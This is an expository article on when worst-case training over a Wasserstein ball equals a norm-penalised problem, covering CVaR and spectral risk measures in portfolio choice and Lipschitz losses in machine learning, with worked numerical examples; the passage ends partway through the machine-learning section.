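# When Wasserstein robust risk minimisation equals a penalised problem: expected loss, coherent risk measures and beyond

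## Worst-case training over a Wasserstein ball and what counts as an exact penalty

Distributionally robust optimisation is a way to make decisions or fit models when the probability distribution behind the data is uncertain. It picks the model with the best worst-case performance over a set of distributions around the data, whereas ordinary training picks the model that does best on the observed data. In the Wasserstein version, the set is a ball containing every distribution reachable from the data by moving probability mass a limited average distance. People often describe this procedure as ordinary training plus a penalty on the size of the model's weights. That description is exact for some objectives, approximate for some and false for others.

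Optimising against the worst case in a set of distributions is an older idea than the Wasserstein version. In their survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) trace it to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of how much stock to order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. They credit Georg Pflug and David Wozabal with the first study of sets defined by transport cost, a 2007 paper on portfolio selection. Much of the theory still uses the vocabulary of financial risk.

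### From average loss to worst-case loss

A linear model with weights β maps a data point z to a single number, the output βᵀz. In regression, z consists of the response y and the inputs x, the weights are β = (1, −b), and the output is the prediction error y − bᵀx. In classification with labels +1 and −1, z is the input multiplied by its label, so the output is positive when the model predicts the right class.

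The simplest way to train such a model is to choose the β with the smallest average loss on the N data points,

(1/N) Σ ℓ(βᵀzᵢ),

where the loss function ℓ puts a cost on each output. Statisticians call this empirical risk minimisation. Its weakness is that weights chosen for doing well on N particular points tend to do worse on new ones. Machine learning calls this overfitting, and decision analysts know the same effect as the optimiser's curse. The standard remedy is a norm penalty: add λ‖β‖ to the average loss, where ‖β‖ measures the size of the weights and the user sets λ, typically by checking performance on held-out data.

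The robust remedy leaves the loss alone and changes the distribution. Write F₀ for the reference distribution, which is usually the empirical distribution with mass 1/N on each data point. Write Bₚ(F₀, ε) for the Wasserstein ball of order p and radius ε around it. The robust problem is

minimise over β: the largest value of ρ(βᵀZ) when Z follows some distribution F in Bₚ(F₀, ε).

Here ρ is any rule that assigns a single number to the distribution of outputs; the simplest case is the average loss. The inner maximum is the worst-case value of ρ at β. When the radius is zero, the problem reduces to ordinary training.

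When the weights β are large, a small movement of the data can change the output a lot, so the worst-case value rises with the size of the weights, as if their size were penalised. For some objectives, this increase is exactly a fixed constant times ε times a norm of β.

### Wasserstein distance

The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the cheapest way of turning one into the other by moving mass. A transport plan pairs a random point Z₀ from the first distribution with a random point Z from the second. For finite p the distance is

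Wₚ(F, F₀) = the smallest value of (E‖Z − Z₀‖ᵖ)^(1/p) over all such plans.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Quantile Regression* (Zhang, Mao and Wang, 2026) extends the definition to p = ∞, where a transport plan is measured by its longest move, ignoring moves of probability zero.

Take four equally likely values 0, 1, 2 and 3, and change them in one of two ways.

| Change | W₁ | W₂ | W∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
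| Move the top value from 3 to 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Move every value up by 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both changes move the mass the same distance on average, but for p > 1 the Wasserstein distance is larger for the first, which concentrates the movement on a quarter of the mass. A ball of radius 0.5 therefore contains both new distributions if p = 1 and only the uniform shift if p = 2 or p = ∞. In general the distance never falls as p rises, so balls of higher order are smaller.

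In an order-1 ball of radius 0.5, one millionth of the mass can move 500,000 units. Under a squared loss, this adds about 250,000 to the average loss. Moving a smaller fraction further adds even more, without limit, so the worst-case value is infinite. In an order-2 ball of the same radius, one millionth of the mass can move only 500 units. This is why the order of the ball has to match the growth of the loss in much of what follows.

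On the real line, an optimal transport plan matches the two distributions in sorted order, smallest with smallest. The Wasserstein distance is then the L^p distance between their quantile functions, and most of the proofs about risk measures use this form.

Other distances give different sets. In a ball based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, for example, every distribution must keep to the support of the reference. Such a ball can contain distributions that reweight the observed data points but not one that slightly alters a data point, whereas a Wasserstein ball can contain both.

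### The dual norm and the projection identity

The norm that measures movement of the data determines a second norm, the dual norm, which measures the weights:

‖β‖∗ = the largest value of βᵀx over all x with ‖x‖ ≤ 1.

The dual norm of the weight vector β is the largest change in the model's output that a unit movement of the data can cause. Suppose β = (3, 4). If the size of a movement is its Euclidean length, the dual norm is also Euclidean and equals √(9 + 16) = 5. If the size is the largest single coordinate change, the dual norm is the sum of absolute weights, 7. If the size is the sum of the absolute coordinate changes, the dual norm is the largest absolute weight, 4. The way we measure movements therefore determines which penalty can appear. The lasso penalty, which is the sum of absolute weights, corresponds to a limit on the largest coordinate change.

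The dual norm is the link between a ball of data distributions, which may live in thousands of dimensions, and the distribution of one number. Let G₀ be the distribution of the output βᵀZ when Z follows the reference F₀. Mao, Wang and Wu (2022), in *Model Aggregation for Risk Evaluation and Robust Optimization*, proved that as the data distribution ranges over Bₚ(F₀, ε), the output distribution ranges over exactly the one-dimensional ball

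Bₚ(G₀, ε‖β‖∗).

They compare this to the way a Euclidean ball projects onto a lower-dimensional ball. Their proof covers the ℓᵃ norms. *On Generalization and Regularization via Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Wu, Li and Mao, 2022) proves the result for any norm and any order from 1 to ∞, and for classification when label changes have infinite cost.

The first half of the proof shows that every data distribution in the ball gives an output distribution in the small ball. For each Z paired with its origin Z₀, the definition of the dual norm gives |βᵀZ − βᵀZ₀| ≤ ‖β‖∗‖Z − Z₀‖, so the outputs move by at most ε‖β‖∗ in the p-th-power average.

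For the other half, take any output distribution in the small ball, and let T be the change in output needed at a given data point to reach it. Choose a direction u of length 1 along which the output changes fastest, meaning βᵀu = ‖β‖∗, and move the data point by (T/‖β‖∗)u. This changes the output by exactly T and moves the point a distance |T|/‖β‖∗. The p-th-power average of these distances is at most ε, so the new data distribution lies in the original ball.

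With weights (3, 4), Euclidean distance and ε = 0.1, the output ball has radius 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. The output increases fastest in the direction (0.6, 0.8). A data point at (1, 2) has output 11. Moving the point by 0.1 in that direction takes it to (1.06, 2.08), where the output is 3.18 + 8.32 = 11.5. No movement of length 0.1 raises the output by more.

The second half of the proof requires the output to be linear and the data to be free to move anywhere. Without linearity, the steepest direction and its slope vary from place to place. If the data are restricted, for example because a coordinate is a pixel brightness between 0 and 1, the required step may leave the permitted range, and the true set of output distributions can then be smaller than the identity gives. When both conditions hold, the identity applies to every objective ρ that depends only on the distribution of the output, because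 it equates two sets of distributions and does not involve ρ. Every later question about a linear model therefore reduces to one about a single scalar distribution and a ball of radius ε‖β‖∗ around it.

Wu and colleagues also use the identity to get a statistical guarantee that the worst-case value bounds the true risk with high probability. If the ball has to contain the true distribution of n-dimensional data, its radius can shrink only like N^(−1/n) in the sample size N, for order 1 and n above 2. With ten dimensions, halving the radius then takes about a thousand times as much data. For the guarantee, only the output distribution matters, and it is one-dimensional, so the radius can shrink like 1/√N and halving it takes four times as much data. The guarantee assumes that the data have light tails and that the allowed weights are bounded and stay away from zero.

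### Risk measures

Average loss is one possible choice of ρ. A risk measure in general is a rule that gives one number to a whole distribution of losses. Suppose that a model's outputs on ten data points, read as losses, are

−2, −1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 6, 10.

The mean is 2. Value-at-Risk (VaR) at level α is the α-quantile, the smallest number with at least a fraction α of the mass at or below it. At level 0.8 this is the eighth value, 3. Conditional Value-at-Risk (CVaR), which Mao and colleagues and much of the finance literature call Expected Shortfall, averages the quantiles beyond α:

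CVaR at level α = 1/(1 − α) × the integral of the quantile function from α to 1.

At level 0.8, CVaR is the average of the worst two losses, 10 and 6, which is 8. When the level falls within a data point's probability mass, the average includes only part of that mass. At level 0.85 it includes all of the 10 and half of the 6, which gives 8.67. CVaR is much more sensitive than VaR to the extreme tail. If the 10 is replaced by 1,000, VaR at level 0.8 stays at 3 while CVaR rises to 503.

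Machine learning, like finance, uses such measures. Wu and colleagues point out that the ν-support vector machine, a standard classifier, minimises the CVaR of the negated output, so it concentrates on the data points it classifies worst.

The mean, VaR and CVaR are all distortion risk measures, which are weighted averages of the quantiles. The mean weights every quantile equally. CVaR at level 0.8 gives weight 5 to each quantile in the worst fifth and zero to the rest. VaR puts all its weight on a single quantile. A distortion risk measure is called spectral if its weights never decrease towards the worst losses, so the mean and CVaR are spectral and VaR is not. Another spectral measure, between the mean and CVaR, gives the quantile at u the weight 2u and equals 3.78 on the ten losses. *Robust distortion riskmetrics under Wasserstein ambiguity* (Liu, Wang and Wang, 2026) covers a wider class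 that also allows negative weights, including measures of spread such as the difference between two quantiles.

Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath proposed in 1999 that a sensible risk measure should satisfy four axioms, and called a measure that does so coherent:

- Monotonicity: if one loss is never larger than another, its risk is no larger.
- Translation: adding a constant c to the loss adds c to the risk.
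- Scaling: doubling the loss doubles the risk, and likewise for any positive factor.
- Diversification: the risk of a sum is at most the sum of the risks.

The mean, CVaR and every other spectral measure are coherent. VaR satisfies the first three axioms but can fail the fourth. In an example with ten equally likely states, one loan loses 10 only in the first state and another loses 10 only in the second. At level 0.9 each loan has a VaR of 0, because it loses nothing in nine of the ten states. Together the loans lose 10 in two of the ten states, so their combined VaR is 10, more than the sum of 0. CVaR at the same level is 10 for each loan and 10 for the pair, less than the sum of 20.

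Kuhn and colleagues explain that, under a mild continuity condition, every coherent risk measure equals the largest expected loss over some set of distributions. For example, CVaR at level 0.8 is the largest mean loss obtainable by reweighting the data so that no point counts more than five times its original share. Taking the worst case of CVaR over a Wasserstein ball therefore combines two worst cases, one over ways of moving the data points and one over ways of reweighting them.

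An expected loss need not be a coherent risk measure of the output. For instance, doubling the output quadruples its mean square, but the scaling axiom requires the risk to double. This affects the form a penalty can take.

### Two exact forms

The first form is additive. An objective has an exact penalty in this sense if

worst-case value at β = ρ(βᵀZ) under F₀ + C ε‖β‖∗

for every reference distribution and every radius, with a constant C that may depend on ρ and on p and on nothing else. The last condition carries the content. Any finite worst-case value equals the reference value plus *some* multiple of ε‖β‖∗, if one is free to solve for the multiple afterwards. The claim is that one number works for all data sets, all radii and all weights.

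The mean output is the simplest case. For the ten losses and an output ball of radius 0.5, the worst-case mean is 2.5 at every order p, because no distribution in the ball can raise the mean by more than 0.5, and moving every loss up by 0.5 achieves this. The penalty constant C is therefore 1. CVaR also has an exact additive penalty, with a constant that depends on α and p.

The second form applies to the p-th root of an expected p-th-power loss:

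(worst-case E[ℓ(βᵀZ)ᵖ])^(1/p) = (E[ℓ(βᵀZ)ᵖ] under F₀)^(1/p) + C ε‖β‖∗.

The mean square of the ten losses is 15.6 at the reference, and its root is 3.95. Over an order-2 ball of radius 0.5, the triangle inequality limits the root to 3.95 + 0.5 = 4.45. Multiplying every loss by 1.127 reaches that limit, since it moves each loss in proportion to its size and the root-mean-square movement is 0.5. The worst-case mean square is therefore 4.45² ≈ 19.8.

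On the squared scale the increase is 4.2 for a radius of 0.5 and 8.9 for a radius of 1, so it is not proportional to the radius. It also contains a cross term, twice the radius times 3.95, which depends on the data. An additive penalty would therefore be wrong for the mean square and is correct only after taking the root. For convex losses, Wu and colleagues determined which loss functions have each form, and both lists are short.

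A worst-case formula can also contain a norm of the weights when neither form holds. Wu and colleagues study AdaBoost's exponential loss over a Wasserstein ball of order ∞. The worst case shifts every output by ε‖β‖∗ in the unfavourable direction, which multiplies the average loss by exp(ε‖β‖∗). With ε = 0.5 and ‖β‖∗ = 1, the factor is about 1.65. The formula is exact and easy to compute, but the increase is proportional to the average loss, so it is not a penalty in either of the two senses above.

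### Three meanings of "equivalent to regularisation"

Papers that call robust training equivalent to regularisation, the general name for adding a penalty, can mean any of three claims.

**Equal worst-case value.** At each weight vector β, the worst-case value equals the penalised objective, as in the two forms above. This implies the other two claims, because two functions that agree everywhere have the same minimum value and the same minimisers. A user also needs this equality to read the penalised training objective as a guarantee for a particular model, including one that is not optimal.

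The two problems have **equal optimal value** when the smallest worst-case value over all permitted weights equals the smallest penalised objective. For a single set of permitted weights, this is weaker than equality at every weight vector, because two functions can share a minimum and differ elsewhere. Wu and colleagues state their results as equal optimal values for every set of permitted weights. They show that this implies equality at every weight vector, because a set can contain just one vector, and the optimal value is then the value at that vector.

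**Equal fitted model.** The two problems have the same optimal weights, though their optimal values may differ. For example, minimising the worst-case mean square gives the same weights as minimising its square root.

For quantile regression, which fits a chosen quantile of the response rather than its mean, Zhang and colleagues proved that the robust and penalised problems have the same optimal value and the same slope coefficients at every order. For orders above 1 and any quantile except the median, however, the intercepts differ, so the two fitted models give different predictions. In these cases, the worst-case value at a fixed intercept is also not the penalised value. The optimal values agree because the intercept is free to take any value, so the single-vector argument does not apply.

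Equality of fitted models also has a looser version, in which the penalty strength λ may depend on the data. Suppose training minimises the root form for squared loss over a convex set of weights. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the same weights also minimise the mean square plus λ‖β‖∗, where λ is 2ε times the root-mean-square output of the fitted model. If ε is 0.1 and that output is 3.95, λ is 0.79. So some norm-penalised problem gives the robust model, but its λ is known only after the fit and changes with the data even when ε is fixed.

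## Exact penalties for CVaR and spectral risk measures in portfolio choice, 2007 to 2014

In portfolio choice, the output βᵀZ of the linear model is the loss on a portfolio. Z is the vector of losses on d assets over some period, with gains as negative losses. The weights β are the fractions of wealth in each asset, so they add up to 1, and a negative weight is a short position, a bet that the asset will fall. Investors usually care more about bad outcomes than about average ones, so ρ is typically CVaR or a similar measure. By 2011 a group at the University of Vienna had shown that, for many such measures, the worst-case value over a Wasserstein ball is the ordinary value plus a norm penalty. Similar results for expected loss appeared in machine learning some years later.

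### From a numerical search to a formula

The problem goes back to *Ambiguity in portfolio selection*, in which Pflug and Wozabal (2007) looked for the portfolio with the best worst case over a confidence set of distributions. In the finance literature, "ambiguity" means uncertainty about the distribution itself, rather than about which outcome a known distribution will produce. Pflug and Wozabal also used the model to put a monetary value on information, since more information shrinks the confidence set and so improves the worst case.

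Pflug and Wozabal had no formula for the worst case in 2007. Their method, as described in *A Review on Ambiguity in Stochastic Portfolio Optimization* (Pflug and Pohl, 2017), starts with a list containing only the empirical distribution and finds the best portfolio for that list. It then searches the Wasserstein ball for the distribution that is worst for this portfolio, adds it to the list and repeats until the search finds nothing worse. To make the search finite, Pflug and Wozabal allowed only distributions on the observed data points, changing the points' probabilities but not their positions. Even so, the search is a non-convex problem.

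The restriction can miss the true worst case. Take the ten losses from the previous section (−2, −1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 6, 10), with CVaR at level 0.8 and an order-1 output ball of radius 0.5. Reweighting the ten values can never raise CVaR above 10, the largest loss, but moving them can raise it to 10.5. According to Pflug and Pohl, the 2007 method needs a large sample before its results come close to those of later methods. Wozabal (2008), in *A Framework for Optimization under Ambiguity*, rewrote the robust problem as a finite but still non-convex problem.

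Pflug, Pichler and Wozabal (2011) derived the formula in *The 1/N investment strategy is optimal under high model ambiguity*, where they worked out the worst-case distribution for a fixed portfolio by hand. Once that distribution is known, the robust CVaR problem is a linear program only slightly larger than the ordinary one. By Pflug and Pohl's counts, a problem with 7 assets and 151 observations needs 160 variables and 158 constraints. A later general method, which does not use the known worst case, needs 462 variables and 4,530 constraints to find the same portfolio.

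### Deriving the penalty from quantiles

The projection identity reduces the problem to a one-dimensional ball of radius r = ε‖β‖∗ around G₀, the distribution of the portfolio loss. For spectral risk measures, the rest of the derivation takes a few lines.

Write the risk measure as a weighted integral of quantiles,

ρ(G) = ∫₀¹ G⁻¹(u) ψ(u) du,

where G⁻¹ is the quantile function of G. The weight function ψ is nonnegative, never decreases in u and integrates to 1. Let T(u) = G⁻¹(u) − G₀⁻¹(u) be the amount by which the loss at quantile u changes. Because the Wasserstein distance on the line is the L^p distance between quantile functions, G lies in the ball exactly when the L^p norm of T, (∫₀¹ |T(u)|ᵖ du)^(1/p), is at most r. The change in risk is

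ρ(G) − ρ(G₀) = ∫₀¹ T(u) ψ(u) du.

Hölder's inequality bounds the integral of a product by the L^p norm of one factor times the L^q norm of the other, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. So the risk rises by at most r‖ψ‖_q, where ‖ψ‖_q = (∫₀¹ ψ(u)^q du)^(1/q).

For p between 1 and infinity, Hölder's inequality becomes an equality when T is proportional to ψ^(q−1). The shift that also uses up the whole radius is

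T(u) = r (ψ(u)/‖ψ‖_q)^(q−1).

For p = 2 the exponent is 1, so each quantile moves in proportion to its weight. The new function G₀⁻¹ + T must be nondecreasing to be a quantile function, and it is, because ψ is nondecreasing and therefore so is T. This step requires the measure to be spectral. It fails for VaR, which puts all its weight on one quantile, because shifting that quantile alone would push it past its neighbours.

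Putting r = ε‖β‖∗ back in gives the result:

worst-case value at β = ρ(βᵀZ) under F₀ + ε‖β‖∗‖ψ‖_q.

The constant C = ‖ψ‖_q depends only on the risk measure and the order of the ball, so this is an exact penalty in the additive form. It also gives a value for the information that Pflug and Wozabal wanted to assess. For a fixed portfolio, the worst-case risk falls by C‖β‖∗ for each unit that better data takes off the radius.

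For example, the spectral measure with weights ψ(u) = 2u equals 3.78 on the ten losses. At order 2, its constant is the square root of ∫₀¹ 4u² du = 4/3, or about 1.155. With an output ball of radius 0.5, the worst-case value is 3.78 + 0.5 × 1.155 ≈ 4.36. The shift is T(u) ≈ 0.87u, so the largest losses rise by almost 0.87 and the smallest hardly change.

Liu and colleagues state the formula in its modern form, for every finite order p and any reference distribution with a finite p-th moment. The weights must still be nondecreasing, but they may be negative and need not integrate to 1. Where a weight is negative, the worst-case shift lowers the loss. They also show that the worst-case distribution is unique for p > 1.

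### CVaR

CVaR at level α gives weight 1/(1 − α) to every quantile above α and none to the rest. The L^q norm of these weights is

‖ψ‖_q = (1 − α)^(1/q) / (1 − α) = (1 − α)^(−1/p),

so the worst-case CVaR is the CVaR at the reference plus (1 − α)^(−1/p) ε‖β‖∗. The constant depends heavily on the order of the ball:

| Level α | p = 1 | p = 2 | p = 4 | p = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.41 | 1.19 | 1 |
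| 0.9 | 10 | 3.16 | 1.78 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 10 | 3.16 | 1 |

Only the worst fraction 1 − α of the mass affects CVaR, so a worst-case distribution moves only that tail. It raises every loss there by the same amount t, which gives a p-th-power average movement of ((1 − α)tᵖ)^(1/p). Setting this equal to r gives t = r(1 − α)^(−1/p), and CVaR rises by exactly t. On the ten losses at level 0.8 with r = 0.5, the tail consists of 6 and 10. At order 1 they become 8.5 and 12.5, and CVaR rises from 8 to 10.5. At order 2 they rise by only 1.12, so CVaR is 9.12. At order infinity no loss can move by more than 0.5, so CVaR is 8.5. The constant multiplying r is then 1 for every spectral measure, because raising every loss by r is a worst case.

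At order 1, the worst case for CVaR is not unique. Moving only the largest loss from 10 to 15 uses the same radius and also gives a CVaR of 10.5.

Pflug and colleagues measure the distance between two vectors of asset losses by the sum of the absolute coordinate changes, so the dual norm of the portfolio weights is the largest absolute weight. Suppose a portfolio holds 50%, 30% and 20% in three assets, with α = 0.9 and ε = 0.01. In an order-1 worst case, the asset with the 50% holding loses an extra 10 percentage points in the worst tenth of scenarios, and the other two assets behave as before. The average movement is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, which equals the radius ε, and CVaR rises by 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The formula gives the same increase, 10 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.05.

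### When no distribution reaches the worst-case value

For p > 1, a worst-case distribution always exists. At p = 1, the constant is the essential supremum of ψ, and a distribution attains the bound only if it moves mass solely at quantiles where ψ equals that value. Liu and colleagues prove that the bound is attained exactly when these quantiles have positive probability. CVaR meets this condition because ψ takes its maximum value over the whole tail.

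The weights ψ(u) = 2u fail this condition because they approach 2 only as u approaches 1. With r = 0.5, moving the top tenth of the mass up by 5 raises the risk by 0.95, and moving the top hundredth up by 50 raises it by 0.995. Moving ever smaller fractions further brings the increase arbitrarily close to 1, but never to 1. The penalty formula is still exact if the worst-case value is understood as a least upper bound, but no single worst-case scenario exists for an investor to examine.

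If the weights are unbounded, the order-1 worst case is infinite. One example is the power distortion, a measure from insurance pricing with weights s(1 − u)^(s−1) for a parameter s between 0 and 1. Their L^q norm is finite only when s is greater than 1/p, so a measure that weights the extreme tail more heavily needs a ball of higher order to keep the worst case finite.

### Wozabal's condition

Pflug and colleagues did not go through quantiles, and neither did Wozabal (2011), in *Robustifying Convex Risk Measures*, which extended their results to a list of common measures. (The journal version is Wozabal's *Robustifying Convex Risk Measures for Linear Portfolios* (2014).) Their argument covers convex risk measures that depend only on the distribution of the loss. Such a measure has a dual form,

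ρ(X) = the largest value of E[XZ] − R(Z) over a family of random variables Z,

where X is the portfolio loss and R is a convex function. In this formula Z is a weighting of scenarios, not the vector of asset losses. The Z that attains the maximum at X is a subgradient: it records how fast the risk rises when the loss in each scenario rises. Its L^q norm is therefore the steepest rate at which the risk can increase, starting from X, per unit of movement in the L^p sense.

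For p > 1, Wozabal's condition is that all subgradients, at every X, have the same L^q norm C. The worst-case value is then the reference value plus Cε‖β‖∗.

The proof has the same two halves as the quantile derivation. Hölder's inequality shows that the risk cannot rise faster than C per unit of movement. It can rise this fast if the reference loss X moves in the direction sign(Z)|Z|^(q−1), where Z is a subgradient at X. Since ρ is a maximum over the whole family, its value at the new point is at least the value Z gives, which is the old value plus C times the distance, however long the move. If the slope were steeper elsewhere, the risk could rise faster than its slope at the reference, and the increase would depend on where the reference lies.

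Spectral measures satisfy the condition because each subgradient rearranges the same weights ψ across scenarios, which leaves the norm unchanged. The standard deviation also satisfies it, because its subgradient is the centred loss divided by the standard deviation, which always has L² norm 1. The subgradient of the variance is twice the centred loss. Its norm is twice the standard deviation, which varies with the data, so Wozabal excludes the variance.

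Even for CVaR, the condition depends on which family of Z is used. If the portfolio loss is constant, then Z = 1 is also a subgradient of CVaR, and its norm is 1 at every order, not (1 − α)^(−1/p). The condition holds if the family contains only the Z that equal 1/(1 − α) on a fraction 1 − α of scenarios and 0 elsewhere. This smaller family still gives CVaR at every X, and the dual form that Pflug and colleagues use allows it.

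At order 2 and with Euclidean distance between loss vectors, Wozabal's formulas give these constants in front of ε‖β‖₂:

| Risk measure | Weight on quantile u | Constant at p = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 1 |
| Mean + γ × standard deviation | depends on the loss | √(1 + γ²) |
| Mean + a × average distance from the median | 1 − a below the median, 1 + a above | √(1 + a²) |
| Power distortion, s above 1/2 | s(1 − u)^(s−1) | s/√(2s − 1) |
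| Wang transform (insurance pricing) | exp(λΦ⁻¹(u) − λ²/2) | exp(λ²/2) |

Here Φ⁻¹ is the quantile function of the standard normal distribution. The second measure can violate the monotonicity axiom, so it is neither coherent nor spectral. This early work already included exact penalties for risk measures that are not coherent.

Two of Wozabal's restrictions turned out to be unnecessary. The first is the stricter condition at order 1, where a subgradient may take only the values 0, C and −C. This rules out the median measure in the table except when a = 1. Liu and colleagues' formula covers that measure at order 1 for every a, with constant 1 + a for positive a. The second is the use of the ℓᵖ norm to measure distance between loss vectors in a ball of order p, which means that an order-1 ball always penalises the largest weight and an order-2 ball always penalises the Euclidean norm. The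 projection identity lets the user choose the order and the norm separately.

The result gave a new interpretation of limiting the norm of the portfolio weights, a practice that finance researchers had proposed to reduce the effect of estimation errors and that portfolio managers already followed. If β minimises the standard deviation plus C ε‖β‖₂, no portfolio with an equal or smaller norm can have a lower standard deviation, since it would also have a lower penalised objective. So β also solves the minimum-variance problem with the norm capped at ‖β‖₂. Conversely, every cap above the smallest feasible norm corresponds to some radius ε.

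Wozabal also obtained a squared penalty, by letting the investor's risk limit loosen with distance from the reference. If the risk may be at most b + cκ² under every distribution within distance κ, and this must hold for all κ, then Cκ‖β‖∗ − cκ² has to stay below the gap between b and the reference risk. The left side is largest at κ = C‖β‖∗/(2c), and the whole family of limits becomes the single constraint

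ρ(βᵀZ) under F₀ + C²‖β‖∗²/(4c) ≤ b.

### Equal weights at a large radius

Dividing money equally among all available assets is an old rule, and Pflug and colleagues cite comparisons in which it did better than most optimised portfolios. Their explanation is that, for risk measures that meet their condition, the robust portfolio approaches equal weights as the radius grows.

With the exact penalty, the investor minimises ρ(βᵀZ) + Cε‖β‖∗ over weights that add up to 1. As ε grows, the penalty outweighs the risk estimated from the data, so the solution approaches the portfolio with the smallest norm. If ‖·‖∗ is the Euclidean norm or the largest absolute weight, that portfolio puts 1/d in each of the d assets.

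Whether the robust portfolio ever reaches equal weights depends on the norm. Suppose there are two assets, with average gains of 2% and zero, and ρ is the mean, so that C = 1. If the portfolio puts 0.5 + t in the better asset and 0.5 − t in the other, its average gain rises by 0.02 per unit of t.

If the penalty is on the largest weight, the norm is 0.5 + |t|, so the penalty grows by ε per unit of |t|. Once ε exceeds 0.02, this outweighs the gain from tilting, and exactly equal weights are optimal. If the penalty is Euclidean, the norm is √(0.5 + 2t²), which is flat at t = 0, so a small tilt adds almost nothing to the penalty. The best t is about 0.035 at ε = 0.2 and about 0.0035 at ε = 2, so the portfolio approaches equal weights as ε grows but never reaches them.

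Pflug and colleagues proved in general that at order 1, with their largest-weight penalty, equal weights are optimal beyond a finite radius, and they gave an upper bound on that radius. At other orders they proved that the optimal weights converge to equal weights as the radius grows. They tested both results on weekly returns of seven indices (stocks from several regions, US Treasury bonds, property and gold) from January 2007 to October 2010. For CVaR at order 1, equal weights became optimal at a radius of 0.026, well under the theoretical bound of 0.0734. A radius of 0.026 allows weekly returns to move by an average of 2.6 percentage points in total across the seven indices, or less than 0.4 points each if spread evenly. For the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation, at order 2, they found no finite threshold, but the portfolios were close to equal weights even at small radii.

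The conclusion depends on how one measures distance and on which part of the distribution is uncertain. If the distance between loss vectors is the largest change in any single coordinate, the penalty is the sum of the absolute weights. That sum is 1 for every portfolio without short positions, so the penalty discourages short-selling but does not encourage diversification. Pflug and Pohl consider an investor who knows the distribution of each asset but not how the assets move together. As that uncertainty grows, the best portfolio becomes concentrated. In the extreme case, the worst arrangement has all assets doing badly at the same time, so the portfolio's CVaR is the weighted average of the individual CVaRs, and the investor minimises it by holding only the asset with the lowest CVaR. *Strategies with minimal norm are optimal for expected utility maximisation* (Carassus and Wiesel, 2025)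 extends the large-radius result to investors who maximise expected utility.

### What the penalty did on market data

Wozabal compared penalised and unpenalised portfolios on five sets of US stock data. Each portfolio choice used the previous 240 months of data for the four monthly sets, which run from 1963 to 2010, and the previous 500 weeks for the weekly set of 100 individual stocks. Wozabal recorded the next period's loss, moved the window forward by one period and repeated the process. The only constraint was that the weights add up to 1. The table gives the CVaR at level 0.95 of the realised losses, as a percentage of wealth.

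| Assets | CVaR minimised, no penalty | CVaR minimised, with penalty | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 portfolios by company size and value | 8.5 | 9.7 | 11.4 |
| 10 industries | 8.9 | 8.1 | 9.9 |
| 25 portfolios by company size and value | 11.0 | 8.4 | 11.7 |
| 48 industries | 11.9 | 8.7 | 11.2 |
| 100 stocks (weekly) | 5.9 | 4.5 | 5.6 |

The penalty hurt performance with six assets and improved it in the other four cases, most of all with 25 or more assets. This is the pattern one would expect from overfitting. With 48 industries and 240 months of data, the unpenalised method did worse than equal weights, and the penalised method did better than both. The penalty also reduced trading between periods in every data set, but in the data set of 25 portfolios it lowered the average monthly return from 2.4% to 1.5%.

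The radius in these tests was set to 1% of the Wasserstein distance between the two halves of the estimation data, because Wozabal considered the available statistical bounds too loose to be useful, especially with many assets. The 1% factor was a choice that had worked well in numerical tests, so the gains in the table may be larger than an investor choosing the factor in advance would have seen.

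## Norm penalties for expected loss in machine learning, 2015 to 2019

Machine learning usually minimises an expected loss, whereas portfolio choice minimises a risk measure such as CVaR. For expected loss, two theorems from 2015 to 2019 show when the Wasserstein robust problem equals a penalised one. Over an order-1 ball, a convex loss with bounded slope has an exact penalty in the additive form. Over an order-2 ball, squared loss has the root form, and minimising the penalised objective gives the square-root lasso. Wu and colleagues and others later generalised both theorems to further losses, orders and risk measures.

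### Robust optimisation before Wasserstein balls

Researchers had already linked penalties to robustness without using probability distributions. In classical robust optimisation, an adversary may disturb the data points within a fixed limit, and the user picks the model with the smallest worst-case loss. In *Regularization via Mass Transportation* (2017), Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani credit Laurent El Ghaoui and Hervé Lebret with the first such link, for least-squares regression.

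The lasso followed with Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robust Regression and Lasso*. Put the N training examples in the rows of a matrix X, with one column per feature, and let the adversary add to each column any vector of Euclidean length at most c. The worst-case length of the error vector is then

‖y − Xb‖₂ + c‖b‖₁.

The disturbances change the error by a sum of column vectors weighted by the entries of b, so they add at most c‖b‖₁ to its length. The adversary reaches this bound by pointing every column's disturbance along the current error, with signs that make the contributions add up. Xu and colleagues minimise the length of the error, not its square, so dividing by √N gives the root-mean-square error plus (c/√N)‖b‖₁. This is the root form of the lasso, whereas the standard lasso adds its penalty to the mean square.

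The same three researchers studied the support vector machine in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* (2008). This classifier uses the hinge loss max(0, 1 − t), where t is the output, so a data point has zero loss once its output reaches 1. If the adversary can move the inputs by an average distance of at most ε, the worst-case average hinge loss equals the ordinary average hinge loss plus ε‖β‖∗, provided that every linear classifier has a positive hinge loss on the training data.

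Without that condition the formula can fail. Suppose there is a single data point with output 3, the weights have dual norm 1 and the budget is 1. By moving the whole point, the adversary can lower the output only to 2, where the hinge loss is still zero, but the formula gives 1. In a Wasserstein ball the adversary may also split the point. Moving 1% of its mass by 100 lowers the output for that part to −97, where the hinge loss is 98, so the average loss is 0.98. Moving smaller fractions further brings the average as close to 1 as one likes.

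### Lipschitz losses over an order-1 ball

Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression*, brought Wasserstein balls to supervised learning. Logistic regression is a classifier with the loss log(1 + e^(−t)). Their 2017 paper extended the result to any convex loss ℓ with a finite Lipschitz constant L, which is the steepest slope of ℓ in absolute value. If the data can move anywhere and the labels are fixed,

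worst-case E[ℓ(βᵀZ)] = E[ℓ(βᵀZ)] under F₀ + L ε‖β‖∗.

The upper bound holds because changing an output changes the loss by at most L times as much. In an order-1 ball, the outputs move by at most r = ε‖β‖∗ on average, so the average loss rises by at most Lr.

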